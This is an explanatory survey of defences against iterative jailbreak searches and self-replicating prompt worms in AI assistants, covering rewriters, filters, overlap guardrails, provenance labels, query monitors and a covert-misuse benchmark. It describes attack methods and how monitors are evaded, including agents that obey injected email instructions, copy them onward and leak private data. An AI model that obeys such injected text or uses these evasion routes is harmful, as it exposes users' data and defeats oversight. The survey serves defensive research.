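Zhao and colleagues say that ProAct does not make the service less useful, because it acts only when the model refuses. But models also refuse some honest questions, and a nurse who asked one would get nonsense that looks like dangerous advice, which is worse than a plain refusal. It would be safer to use decoys only for families that a review has confirmed. The provider should also record each decoy as a refusal, so that it doesn't look like a successful attack in the logs.

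### A defence that learns during the attack

Scores from earlier generations also become unreliable if the safeguard changes while the search is running. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) built such a defence in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*. A small language model rewrites every prompt before the target model receives it and keeps learning during the attack.

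Before deployment, the rewriter is trained to recover the plain request hidden in each of a set of known jailbreaks. It then learns by trial and error, getting a high reward when the target model's reply to the rewritten prompt resembles a refusal if the original was harmful, or a good answer if it was harmless.

During use, a program checks each reply for any of 208 refusal phrases. If it finds one, it treats the prompt as harmful and trains the rewriter to make refusal more likely. In the experiments, the rewriter updated after every five prompts. The reward for these updates is

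$$R=S(y,y_d)-\alpha\,\|\theta_o-\theta_r\|^2,$$

where $S$ measures the similarity between the reply $y$ and a standard refusal $y_d$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term penalises the rewriter for moving its current parameters $\theta_o$ far from their values before deployment, $\theta_r$. The rewriter also practises again on some of its old training examples, both harmful and harmless, so that it doesn't forget them.

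An iterative attack sends many near-copies of one prompt, which would push the rewriter in the same direction again and again. Kaneko and colleagues therefore split each proposed update into a part $g^{\parallel}$ that points along the average of recent updates and a part $g^{\perp}$ that is new. The rewriter applies

$$g'=\lambda g^{\parallel}+g^{\perp},$$

with $\lambda=0.01$. If recent updates point along the first axis and the next proposal is $(3,1)$, the rewriter moves by $(0.03,1)$. Without this damping, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded about 11 percentage points more often.

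Kaneko and colleagues ran five attacks against the defended models, testing each one against a rewriter trained without that attack's prompts. AutoDAN ran for up to 100 generations. In PAIR, a language model revised a prompt up to 20 times, while TAP explored several branches of revisions using at most 40 prompts. LLMStinger trained an attacking model on feedback from its attempts. I-GCG optimises a suffix using information from inside the target model, so they could not run it against GPT-4o mini. The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard classified as harmful.

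| Attack | Target model | No defence | Rewriter without updates | Rewriter with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | GPT-4o mini | 67% | 40% | 23% |
| AutoDAN | OLMo 2 13B | 82% | 55% | 38% |
| AutoDAN | Llama 3 70B | 91% | 51% | 33% |
| Other attacks | GPT-4o mini | 62–73% | 41–47% | 24–33% |
| Other attacks | OLMo 2 13B | 78–90% | 48–58% | 32–37% |
| Other attacks | Llama 3 70B | 91–99% | 45–62% | 30–36% |

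A rewriter that learned during the attack lowered AutoDAN's success rate by 17 or 18 points more than the fixed rewriter did. The best of the older rewriting defences in the comparison left the rate at 45% to 51%. Roughly a quarter to two fifths of the attacks still worked against the learning rewriter, so a provider could not rely on it alone.

For harmless prompts, Kaneko and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to a good reference answer. With the full defence, it fell from 6.8 to 5.9 for GPT-4o mini, from 7.2 to 6.3 for OLMo 2 and from 7.4 to 7.0 for Llama 3, though the last change was not statistically significant. The rewriting produced the improvement, while the updates during use raised perplexity by 0.2 for each model and added only a few milliseconds to the response time. But perplexity doesn't measure wrongful refusals, which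 are the main risk for an innocent user.

### Using one family against its relatives

A confirmed family gives the provider examples of a method that other attackers may also be using. To get more training data from such examples, Peng, Michael and colleagues (*Rapid Response*, 2024) had a language model study a successful jailbreak and write up to 1,000 variants in the same style for other harmful requests. They then trained a filter on the variants and on harmless prompts.

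The benchmark used six attack strategies, including PAIR but no genetic algorithm, against GPT-4o and two small open models. After seeing one example of each strategy, the best filter reduced the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% when they used the same strategies and by 93.6% when they used altered versions it had not seen. Averaged over both groups, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter had no generated variants and 1.3% when it had all of them. Search patterns written by a language model also worked well on the original strategies but lost more of their effect on the altered versions.

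The best filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts from WildChat than before. Peng and colleagues caution that this may be partly because the filter was also trained on WildChat prompts. They also point out that a provider has to see a jailbreak succeed before it can learn from it, so even a fast update comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm. A provider that monitors families may be able to learn from dozens of failed variants before the search succeeds.

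Updating a memory is faster than retraining a filter. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes MAAG, a detector that stores the target model's hidden states for known attacks and known harmless prompts. For each new prompt, MAAG retrieves the most similar stored states, averages those from attacks and those from harmless prompts separately, and classifies the prompt by the closer average. One language model then drafts a reply, and another checks whether the draft and the initial classification make sense. MAAG can then add the new prompt to its memory.

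Leng and colleagues tested MAAG with five open models and six attacks. It caught 94% to 99% of AutoDAN prompts, depending on the model. For requests translated into Zulu, the figure was 92% with one model but only 19% with two others. The abstract gives an overall accuracy of 98%, but the models' averages over the six attacks ranged from about 70% to 93%. Some rival detectors scored zero, which suggests that these figures count only attack prompts and so don't measure false alarms.

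The memory did not always help. In one experiment, removing it lowered detection of PAIR from 76% to 57% but raised detection of requests in Base64, a simple text encoding, from 60% to 88%. When the memory was the only detector, it caught 95% of AutoDAN prompts and none of the Base64 requests.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Even a good filter becomes outdated over several months. *JailbreaksOverTime* measures this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

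Retraining every week would help, but people would have to label the new prompts. The researchers instead had the detector label each week's prompts and trained the next version on those labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as with human labels.

It worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most new ones. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates, which the researchers combined with different harmful questions. The result therefore applies mainly to finished templates that many people reuse. Prompts from a search still in progress could change much faster.

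The method did much worse when the detector started with only one week of human-labelled data. The table shows the share of jailbreaks the detector missed at a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

| Retraining | With its own labels | With human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Monthly | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |

A second method, called active monitoring, tests what a suspected jailbreak does instead of how it is worded. It starts with prompts that drew a harmful reply. A language model separates the template from the harmful question in each prompt. The program then inserts ten other harmful questions into the template, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the new prompts to a small model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the template is probably a reusable jailbreak. A prompt that works only for its original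 question would draw refusals or ten replies about the same kind of harm.

Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn harmful replies, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts. It did worse than the retrained detector on familiar attacks but better on new ones. Neither method had seen AutoDAN prompts before. Active monitoring caught 51% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew harmful replies, compared with 10% for the retrained detector. On GCG, the predecessor of I-GCG, the figures were 79% and 14%.

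Active monitoring can't prevent the first successful attack because it acts only after a harmful reply. It also isn't designed for attacks that evolve a separate prompt for each request, as REPRO does. Its best use may be to find new templates for people to check and add to the filter's training data.

### Bad examples and errors that feed themselves

If a detector labels a new jailbreak as harmless, the next version trains on that label and becomes more likely to miss later variants. *JailbreaksOverTime* contains some evidence of this. A detector retrained only on the half of the prompts it was least sure about, to save computing time, missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%. A detector that never retrained missed 2.0%, and one that retrained on everything missed 0.2%.

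Errors can also build up in the other direction. The rewriter by Kaneko and colleagues treats every refused prompt as harmful, so a wrongly refused question trains it to refuse similar questions more firmly. About a third of the prompts in their experiment were harmful. In a real service attackers are rare, and many refusals would involve honest users with sensitive questions. The practice on old harmless examples should limit the damage, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would work when harmful prompts are much rarer. The response to a successful jailbreak contains no refusal phrase, so it doesn't trigger an update.

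An attacker could cause such errors on purpose to make the filter accept a certain style of prompt or block ordinary customers. The published tests barely cover this risk. *JailbreaksOverTime* assumes that attackers don't know about the detector. Kaneko and colleagues tested attacks that adapt to the defended model's replies, but none designed to mislead the rewriter's training. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a rapid response system works may be able to exploit it, and call for more research.

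A provider can keep new examples separate until something other than the detector has confirmed them. MAAG similarly holds new prompts in a short-term memory that it doesn't use for detection, although the models that check them can also make mistakes. A provider can also limit how many training examples come from one family. The *JailbreaksOverTime* data average only about 540 prompts a week, so a single search of 1,000 queries would have outnumbered everything else in a typical week's training data. Before each update goes live, the provider can test it on a fixed set of human-labelled prompts, including many harmless ones that resemble attacks, and keep the previous version in case the new one starts refusing legitimate users.

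## Detecting prompts that copy themselves between applications

An attacker has to send a self-replicating prompt only once. After that, ordinary people's applications pass it on, so suspending the accounts that send it would punish the victims.

### How the prompt travels, and how far

An email assistant might store incoming mail and look up related messages whenever it writes something, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker emails the user a prompt injection, and the assistant stores it. Days later, the user asks for a reply to somebody else, and the assistant retrieves the attacker's email as background. If the model follows the instructions in that email, it repeats them in the reply, perhaps along with private information from other messages. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the process can repeat.

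The fitness of such a prompt is the number of further systems it reaches. Epidemiologists use a similar measure, the reproduction number $R$, which is the average number of new infections that each infected case causes. For the email assistant, it is

$$R=n\times r\times c.$$

Here $n$ is the number of emails an infected assistant writes to assistants that aren't infected yet. The reading rate $r$ is the chance that the infected assistant retrieves the stored prompt while writing one of these emails, and the copying rate $c$ is the chance that it then repeats the prompt in the email. The table uses invented numbers, with $n=10$, $r=0.5$ and 100 infected assistants at the start.

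| Copying rate | $R$ | New infections in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | about 13 | about 6 | about 3 |

If $R$ is below 1, the outbreak dies out. In the bottom row, the first 100 infections lead to about 100 more in total. If $R$ is above 1, the outbreak grows until the prompt runs out of new assistants to reach. These are averages, so a prompt with $R=2$ starting from one assistant has about an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$) of spreading to no others.

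A guardrail that stops a share $d$ of the copies lowers the reproduction number to $R(1-d)$. To end the outbreak, it needs

$$d>1-\frac{1}{R},$$

which means more than half of the copies when $R=2$. A guardrail can therefore miss many individual copies and still contain the prompt, provided that enough applications use it.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates the reproduction number $R$ for AI agents as the number of peers an agent contacts in each cycle multiplied by the attack's success rate. With an assumed five peers, $R$ is 2.0 to 4.2, depending on the model. The formula counts an attack as successful only if its harmful task also runs. When Zhang and colleagues blocked that task, the success rate fell to zero, so the formula would have given $R=0$, but infected agents still passed the prompt on in 70% of trials. To detect whether a prompt is spreading, a defender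 should therefore count all copies, whether or not they do any harm.

### Comparing what a model reads with what it writes

A guardrail can detect a self-replicating prompt by checking whether a model's output resembles its input. It can do this within one application after a single exchange. It doesn't need a history of queries, unlike a monitor that detects an evolutionary search by comparing an attacker's prompts with one another.

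The other signals, such as a burst of queries, a series of refusals or an improving score, are mostly absent because the attacker may have sent only one email. A provider whose model runs in many applications could also look for text that appears in one application's output and then in both the input and the output of another, but a popular newsletter that people forward to each other would produce the same pattern.

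### Morris II

The best-known study of this threat is *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024). It describes Morris II, a research worm named after the Morris Worm, which spread across the internet in 1988. The researchers tested Morris II on an email assistant they had built, using real emails from the energy company Enron.

In the main experiment, each of 20 employees had a store of 100 emails plus the worm. The assistant, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, then wrote 1,000 replies, 1,000 expanded versions of users' drafts, and 1,000 new emails based on a subject line. When the assistant read 20 stored emails at a time, about 20% of the replies and expanded drafts contained both the worm and private information. New emails contained both less often, because a short subject line rarely led the assistant to retrieve the worm.

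At an infection rate of 20%, an assistant that writes ten emails to uninfected assistants infects two of them on average. The rate depends heavily on how the application retrieves mail. When the assistant read 60% of its stored emails, it retrieved the worm 57.1% of the time with one embedding model and 19.9% with another.

Cohen and colleagues also passed the worm through chains of 20 employees, this time making sure each assistant read it. The worm survived more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh step, but by the twentieth the rate fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how much other mail the assistant read. They counted only exact copies, so these figures may miss altered copies that still worked. All the models they tested are old as of October 2026.

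### The Virtual Donkey

Cohen and colleagues also built a guardrail called the Virtual Donkey. It compares each email the assistant writes with every email the assistant read while writing it, using three standard measures of overlap. BLEU counts shared word sequences. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between. METEOR matches individual words and can also match some related forms and synonyms. The guardrail feeds the highest score on each measure into a small classifier. If the classifier raises an alarm, the user decides whether to send the email. The guardrail needs no extra call to a language model, so it is fast and uses little compute.

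To create data for the classifier, the researchers had the assistant answer 50 emails for each of 100 Enron employees. It answered each email twice, once with ten harmless emails as background and once with the worm replacing one of those ten. This produced 5,000 harmless replies and 5,000 infected ones. The researchers trained the classifier on 70% of the replies and tested it on the rest. It flagged every infected reply in the test and 1.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, someone whose assistant writes 20 emails a day would get about three false alarms every ten working days.

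All the infected replies came from the same worm, so the perfect score mostly shows that the guardrail can recognise copies of that text. Cohen and colleagues also appear to have chosen the threshold using the test scores, which makes the result look better than it would on new emails. At the default threshold, the false-positive rate was 2.8%.

They then tested the trained guardrail on five unseen sets of 3,000 emails each. Three sets gave the worm a different task, one replaced its jailbreak with 20 others, and one used Hillary Clinton's published emails instead of Enron's.

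| Test set | True-positive rate, default threshold | False-positive rate per harmless email, default threshold | False-positive rate if the guardrail must catch every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: write like a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Task: add a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Task: advertise a shop | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Clinton emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

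Cohen and colleagues call the guardrail robust to unseen worms, and at the default threshold it mostly was. They also consider it essential to catch every worm, but doing so would have made the guardrail useless on four of the five sets.

The guardrail can stop a worm without detecting every copy, as long as it keeps the reproduction number $R$ below 1. Even the lowest detection rate in the table, 93.6%, would cut $R$ from 2 to about 0.13 if every application had the guardrail and every user heeded its warnings. If only half of the applications had it, $R$ would be about 1.06, and the worm would still spread slowly. Adding the guardrail to more applications can therefore matter more than raising its detection rate by the last few percent.

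These calculations assume that future worms resemble those in the tests. Cohen and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get past the guardrail, and they acknowledge that it may be vulnerable to them.

The labels in the data are another weakness. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, examined the data released with DonkeyRail, a later public version of the guardrail. In four of the five files with worm examples, text was labeled as a worm exactly when it contained one fixed phrase from the original prompt. The labels therefore recorded whether that phrase had survived, not whether the copy could still affect another assistant. Xiao also found a mistake in how the code calculates error rates at a fixed threshold. Correcting it lowers the false-positive rate of the three-measure classifier only from 2.2% to 1.9%, but lowers that of one simpler version from 50% to 1.5%.

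### Harmless copying

People often ask email assistants to copy text. A forwarded message contains the whole original, a reply may quote the question it answers, and a sales team may send the same template to every customer. A guardrail that detects text overlap will tend to flag all of these.

Xiao measured how prompts copy themselves using a harmless stand-in for a worm. A stored email contained an instruction to do a small sum with a ticket number and pass the instruction on. Each assistant in a chain of three received a new number, so it couldn't copy an earlier answer. A copy counted as working if the next two assistants both did the sum correctly.

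Of the 72 versions of the instruction tested, 19 produced working copies with GPT-6 Luna and none did with GPT-6.1 Sol. DonkeyRail missed eight of those 19 at its default threshold. Xiao then had each model write 192 legitimate replies, in which the user had explicitly allowed any copying. DonkeyRail flagged 70 of Luna's replies and 98 of Sol's.

| What the user asked for | False alarms with Luna | False alarms with Sol |
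|---|---|---|
| Ordinary acknowledgement | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Paraphrase of an email | 2 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Word-for-word quotation | 37 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Reuse of a template | 31 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Luna often failed to copy the full text, which probably explains its lower numbers. DonkeyRail flagged the result whenever either model completed a quotation or template as asked.

Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. Xiao found a threshold that gave no false alarms on a first set of Luna's harmless replies, but it gave 15 on the test replies, which used new templates, and caught only one of the 19 working copies. In an earlier version of the experiment, ignoring passages marked as quotations removed every correct detection but none of the 128 false alarms.

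Half of the legitimate requests called for heavy copying, so these false-positive rates don't apply to ordinary email. The test also included few working copies, and all of them carried the same basic instruction. But it does show that overlap can't distinguish a worm from a quotation the user asked for.

Sometimes the text alone isn't enough to determine whether an action is allowed. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a contact list, and company policy allows this for one recipient but not for another. If the guardrail receives the same request, stored email and reply in both cases, it must give the same verdict, which will be wrong in one of them. Xiao built 64 pairs like this. A detector given only the text classified half of the cases correctly, while one with access to the policy classified them all correctly.

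### What rewording does to the copies

A prompt can also change as it travels, because a model may paraphrase or summarise it. This makes exact matching harder, but it can make the prompt worse at spreading. Zhang and colleagues followed chains of up to five infections in an isolated test network. When a model rewrote the prompt at every step, the chains had an average length of 3.0. When the prompt travelled in unchanged files, the averages were 4.1 and 4.8 for two routes. The rewritten instructions gradually became vaguer and sounded less authoritative. The routes also differed in other ways, so rewording may not explain the whole gap.

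A defender can't count on this decay. The Russian technology publication Xakep reports in *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026) that Papadopoulos and colleagues passed four prompts with practical tasks through 20 agents in a row. All four survived, and some changed and infected new agents more successfully than the originals. In a large network, copies that improved by accident would spread more often than the others, so selection could continue without an attacker's program.

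### Tracking where text came from

A guardrail can avoid the problem of wording by recording the source of each text. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) proposes one such defence, RTW-A, for agents that keep files and memories between sessions.

The software that runs the agent labels every file. Text from outside counts as untrusted, and so does everything the model writes after reading untrusted text. A reworded copy therefore gets the same label as an exact one. To spread through a file $f$, a prompt needs three events in this order:

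$$W(f,t_w)\prec R(f,t_r)\prec A(t_a).$$

Untrusted text enters the file ($W$), the model later reads it ($R$), and the agent then takes a high-risk action ($A$), such as sending a message, changing its memory or running a program. The symbol $\prec$ means "comes before".

RTW-A interrupts this sequence in two places. It does not load an untrusted file into the model while the agent can still take high-risk actions. Agents often have to read new outside material, such as an incoming email, and after an agent reads it, RTW-A blocks high-risk actions or requires approval for them until the agent starts with a fresh context or a check outside the model clears the text. RTW-A also locks the files that define the agent's role and rules, and it allows only short, structured entries in long-term memory.

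Zha and Wang prove that no attacker-controlled text can complete the sequence, across any number of agents or files. Their proof covers the two ways such text can reach the model. If it comes from a file that someone wrote to earlier, the first rule stops the model from reading it. If it comes directly from outside, the second rule stops the action that would pass it on.

The theorem assumes that the controlling software sees every relevant read and every high-risk action, so an agent that can write to the disk by another route breaks the guarantee. It also assumes that labels last between sessions and stay with a file when somebody renames it, and that the system starts with a reliable record of which files are clean. The model must never be able to clear a label itself, because an attacker could inject an instruction to do so.

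The proof requires the second rule to refuse every high-risk action, but the design also lets a person approve one. An email assistant reads outside mail all day, so it would need approval for almost every message it sends. A user who habitually clicks "approve" could let the prompt through. Harmless forwards would need approval too, so RTW-A replaces false alarms with extra work for the user.

Zha and Wang tested RTW-A on one of the three agent systems they studied, where it blocked all of their own attacks. They report that it did not disrupt normal work, but give no figures for this or for any delay.

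Source labels could also reduce false alarms from a similarity check. If the Virtual Donkey checked only for overlap with untrusted text, it wouldn't flag a user for reusing her own template, though it would still flag her for quoting a customer's email.

### Spread outside the laboratory

A brief search of news coverage in October 2026 found demonstrations and simulations, but no documented outbreak among real users. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one spreading through public email systems.

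Security researcher Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy those instructions into new documents (Joos, 2026, *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*). Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026, but two attempts to fix it failed. After 144 days, Måløy published his findings without the text of the prompt.

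OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that its automated attack tester, GPT-Red, had found self-replicating prompt injections in simulated agents. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents copied the injected instructions into their own emails and files, and that OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation.

The lack of reported outbreaks is only weak evidence that none has happened. A prompt that copied itself without doing visible harm could go unnoticed in any application that doesn't compare its model's inputs and outputs.

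## Where similarity-based detection fails and how to test for it

A monitor that compares prompts can catch an evolutionary search only if the failed attempts reach the provider, stay in its history, resemble one another and stand out from ordinary traffic. An attack can break any of these conditions, sometimes by accident.

### When few or no failed attempts arrive

If an attacker runs the whole search on an openly released model, the provider receives only the finished prompt, with no variants to group, no bursts of queries and no falling refusal rate. Stateful detection has always had this gap. Chen and colleagues built their detector to recognise the process of making an attack, and proposed combining it with a separate defence against attacks that transfer from another model.

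If an attacker puts hundreds of questions into one finished template, the resulting prompts are easy to group. If they use it only once, the provider has just that prompt and its reply, so it has to rely on single-prompt filters, a library of known jailbreaks and a check of the reply. Some templates need adjusting to work on the commercial model, though, and those attempts leave a short series of related prompts in the logs.

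A search as short as REPRO's causes almost the same problem, because it may end before the monitor has enough related prompts to raise an alarm. The provider may still catch an attacker who has many harmful requests. At REPRO's median of 24 queries per request, 100 requests produce 2,400 queries, and a tool that reuses the same few strategies may produce similar prompts across requests.

### When the campaign is spread out

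Attackers who spread queries over many accounts can evade a monitor that keeps a separate history for each account, but not one that keeps a shared history. Brown and colleagues designed their monitor for attackers who can open unlimited accounts, and real campaigns have come close to having that ability. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to copy the abilities of Claude, the company's model, and attributes them to rival laboratories. Together, the campaigns sent more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller's network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

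Two kinds of evidence remained: variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, and the accounts shared payment methods, timing or technical details. But copying a model takes an enormous number of queries, and a jailbreak search that sends 1,000 queries from 1,000 accounts leaves much less evidence for linking the accounts.

Spreading queries over time works against any history that drops old entries. Longer storage helps, and a provider can also add up weak evidence from week to week. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* applies a standard result to this case. If weekly scores are independent, the best test with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ needs on average about

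$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

weeks to detect a campaign, where $D$ measures how much the scores in campaign weeks differ from those in ordinary weeks. With $\alpha=1\%$ and $D=0.5$, that is about nine weeks. An attacker who halves $D$ doubles the wait but doesn't become invisible.

This reasoning fails if the campaign changes the provider's baseline for an ordinary week. In the same study, a campaign that grew slowly during the calibration period cut the detection rate of the most robust detector from 98% of weeks to 32%, and the rates of two others from at least 80% to 2% or less. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping frozen copies of older baselines and checking whether its alarm thresholds drift.

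### When the variants don't look alike

Similarity-based detection can fail to link two prompts that ask for the same thing in unrelated words, or in encodings that the embedding model can't interpret. A looser similarity threshold would also match more ordinary prompts, a trade-off that *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* analyses. The replies are often better evidence, because if the model answers both versions of a request, its answers cover the same subject. Encoded replies would hide this. Bursts of requests and links between accounts also remain useful because they don't depend on wording.

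A search can also make its candidates less similar to one another, as the version of ToxSearch that maintains separate species does. *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026) presents a security tester whose fitness score gives 10% of its weight to novelty and diversity of lineage. Such terms make the prompts in the logs harder to group by similarity, because a prompt that resembles its relatives scores lower.

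Prompts within one species still resemble each other. If a search spreads 1,000 queries over 20 species, each species has about 50 prompts. The species may also start at the same time, arrive in the same bursts and contain the same test questions, so a provider can sometimes link them.

### When harmless groups look the same

A campaign can be detected only if it stands out from the most closely coordinated harmless group of the same period. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* calls this the benign-coordination barrier and proves that no query-based test can overcome it when a harmless group behaves exactly like the campaign.

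Suppose such a group turns up in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and let $\beta$ be the chance that the monitor raises an alarm in a week with a campaign. The harmless group sends statistically identical queries, so it also raises an alarm with probability $\beta$ when it turns up. Those weeks alone produce false alarms at a rate of $\pi\beta$. A provider that tolerates a rate of $\alpha$ therefore has to accept

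$$\beta\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If the group appears in one week out of five, a provider that allows false alarms in 1% of weeks can catch the campaign in at most 5% of weeks.

The hardest real case for similarity-based detection is a relay, which forwards other people's requests. The study cites one from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that sent almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. If these requests follow the same pattern as other customers' requests, their content won't reveal the relay. A jailbreak search hidden in this traffic is easier to detect than the relay itself, because the search's variants have to pass through the relay and can still match each other.

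Large volumes of harmless traffic can hide even a campaign that would otherwise stand out. In the main experiments, 50 attacking accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts compared, but they would make up only 0.05% of 100,000 accounts. When attacking accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total, no detector was both sensitive and reliable. In simulated larger populations, the attacking accounts still scored above the alarm threshold as a group, but the detector no longer picked out the right accounts.

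Finding some of a campaign's accounts by other means can solve that problem. When the detector started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of the full set, although this test assumed the campaign's size was known and used thresholds set on the test data. For an evolving jailbreak, a provider could find the first accounts through payment records, repeated refusals or harmful replies, and then search for prompts similar to theirs.

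### Judging the whole sequence

Feng, Hooda and colleagues showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) that attackers defeated stateful image defences by adapting to them. In *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues reply that those defences judged each new image only by its closest match. Their own system, QPA, judges the pattern across a whole series of queries.

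QPA links each new picture to the most similar earlier one, provided that the similarity exceeds a minimum taken from ordinary pictures. Linked pictures form a graph $G$, much like the family tree of the umbrella advertisements. The graph's score is the sum of the similarities on its links:

$$S(G)=\sum_{e\in G} w_e.$$

Suppose a detector flags pairs with a similarity of 0.5 or more. An attacker who keeps each picture's similarity to its closest predecessor at 0.4 never triggers it. But after 20 pictures, the graph has 19 links and a score of 7.6. By comparison, three almost identical holiday photographs with two links of 0.9 score only 1.8.

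A statistical test then flags graphs with unusually high scores, and a small neural network, trained on graphs from attacks and from harmless queries, classifies the flagged graphs as attacks or harmless. Without the network, the false-positive rate in one set of tests rose from 0% to an average of 5.3%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested QPA on four image collections with six kinds of attack. They compared it with Blacklight and with PIHA, a similar detector that uses a different type of fingerprint.

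| Average result | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection coverage, ordinary attacks | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| False-positive rate per harmless query | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Queries before detection | 5.1 | 5.0 | 20.2 |
| Success rate of the strongest adaptive attack | 77.6% | 87.7% | 4.1% |
| False-positive rate on stills from videos | 31.7% | 23.7% | 0.2% |

PIHA's averages leave out one of the four datasets. QPA needs about four times as many queries as competing methods to detect an attack, though this hardly matters for image attacks that need thousands of queries. QPA also examines only graphs with more than 15 images. Two of the adaptive attacks still succeeded 20% and 18% of the time on CIFAR-10, because they sometimes finished within ten queries.

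Like Blacklight, QPA can lose track of an attacker who waits for its daily reset. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an average attack of 6,721 queries would take 333 days this way. At the same pace, a search of 24 queries would take two days.

The researchers tested QPA only on images, and it depends on fingerprints that suit the material. With prompts, harmless traffic could score higher than any attack. The stills in the test came from 100 different videos and formed many scattered groups, but a company that sends one template 10,000 times would form a single enormous graph, which the neural network would have to recognise as harmless. That network was also trained on the same kinds of attack it was tested on. The adaptive attack received QPA's verdicts, but it was built to get around comparisons of single pairs, so the 4.1% doesn't show how well QPA would detect an attack designed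 to evade its graph analysis.

### A benchmark for covert misuse

Few comparable tests exist for language models. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*) introduces BSD, a benchmark that measures both how much a guarded model helps an attacker and how easily a defender can notice the misuse.

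They assume an attacker who has a weak model without safeguards and can also query a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The help that the strong model gives on a set of tasks $T$ is the misuse uplift,

$$\Delta(T)=r_{\text{attack}}(T)-r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model minus the share the weak model completes alone. This can be large only if the tasks are too hard for the weak model. Testing a defence also requires tasks that guarded models refuse, and many earlier test sets failed one or both conditions.

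Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, to make them more harmful. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions met these criteria.

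Each attack could send the strong model twelve queries per task. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%, and splitting each question into innocent-looking parts raised it to 50.6%. Splitting had no such advantage on models that refuse less. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 82.0% with split questions and 88.7% with the best jailbreaks.

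To measure detection, the researchers compared attack prompts based on BSD questions with prompts made in the same way from WMDP questions that models answer without refusing. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split questions. After training on a fifth of the prompts, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

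They then judged whole users, each with between 10 and 400 past queries. A detector that read only the most recent queries worked when half of them were harmful but failed when the attacker diluted the harmful queries with more harmless ones. A better version kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model read them together. This raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the retrained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger Llama 3 70B. Memory therefore helped most when the model could reason about what the prompts had in common. Every detector still produced many false positives when the harmful queries were heavily diluted.

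All these results assume that the provider can trace a user's queries to one stable account. The benchmark does not test account rotation. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues argue in an appendix that rotation takes money and effort, that stricter identity or payment checks could make it harder, and that frequent account changes may themselves look suspicious. They also cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning accounts, but note that Anthropic did not explain how the attackers divided their work among identities. The 24,000 accounts in the model-copying campaigns suggest that a well-funded attacker can bear the cost.

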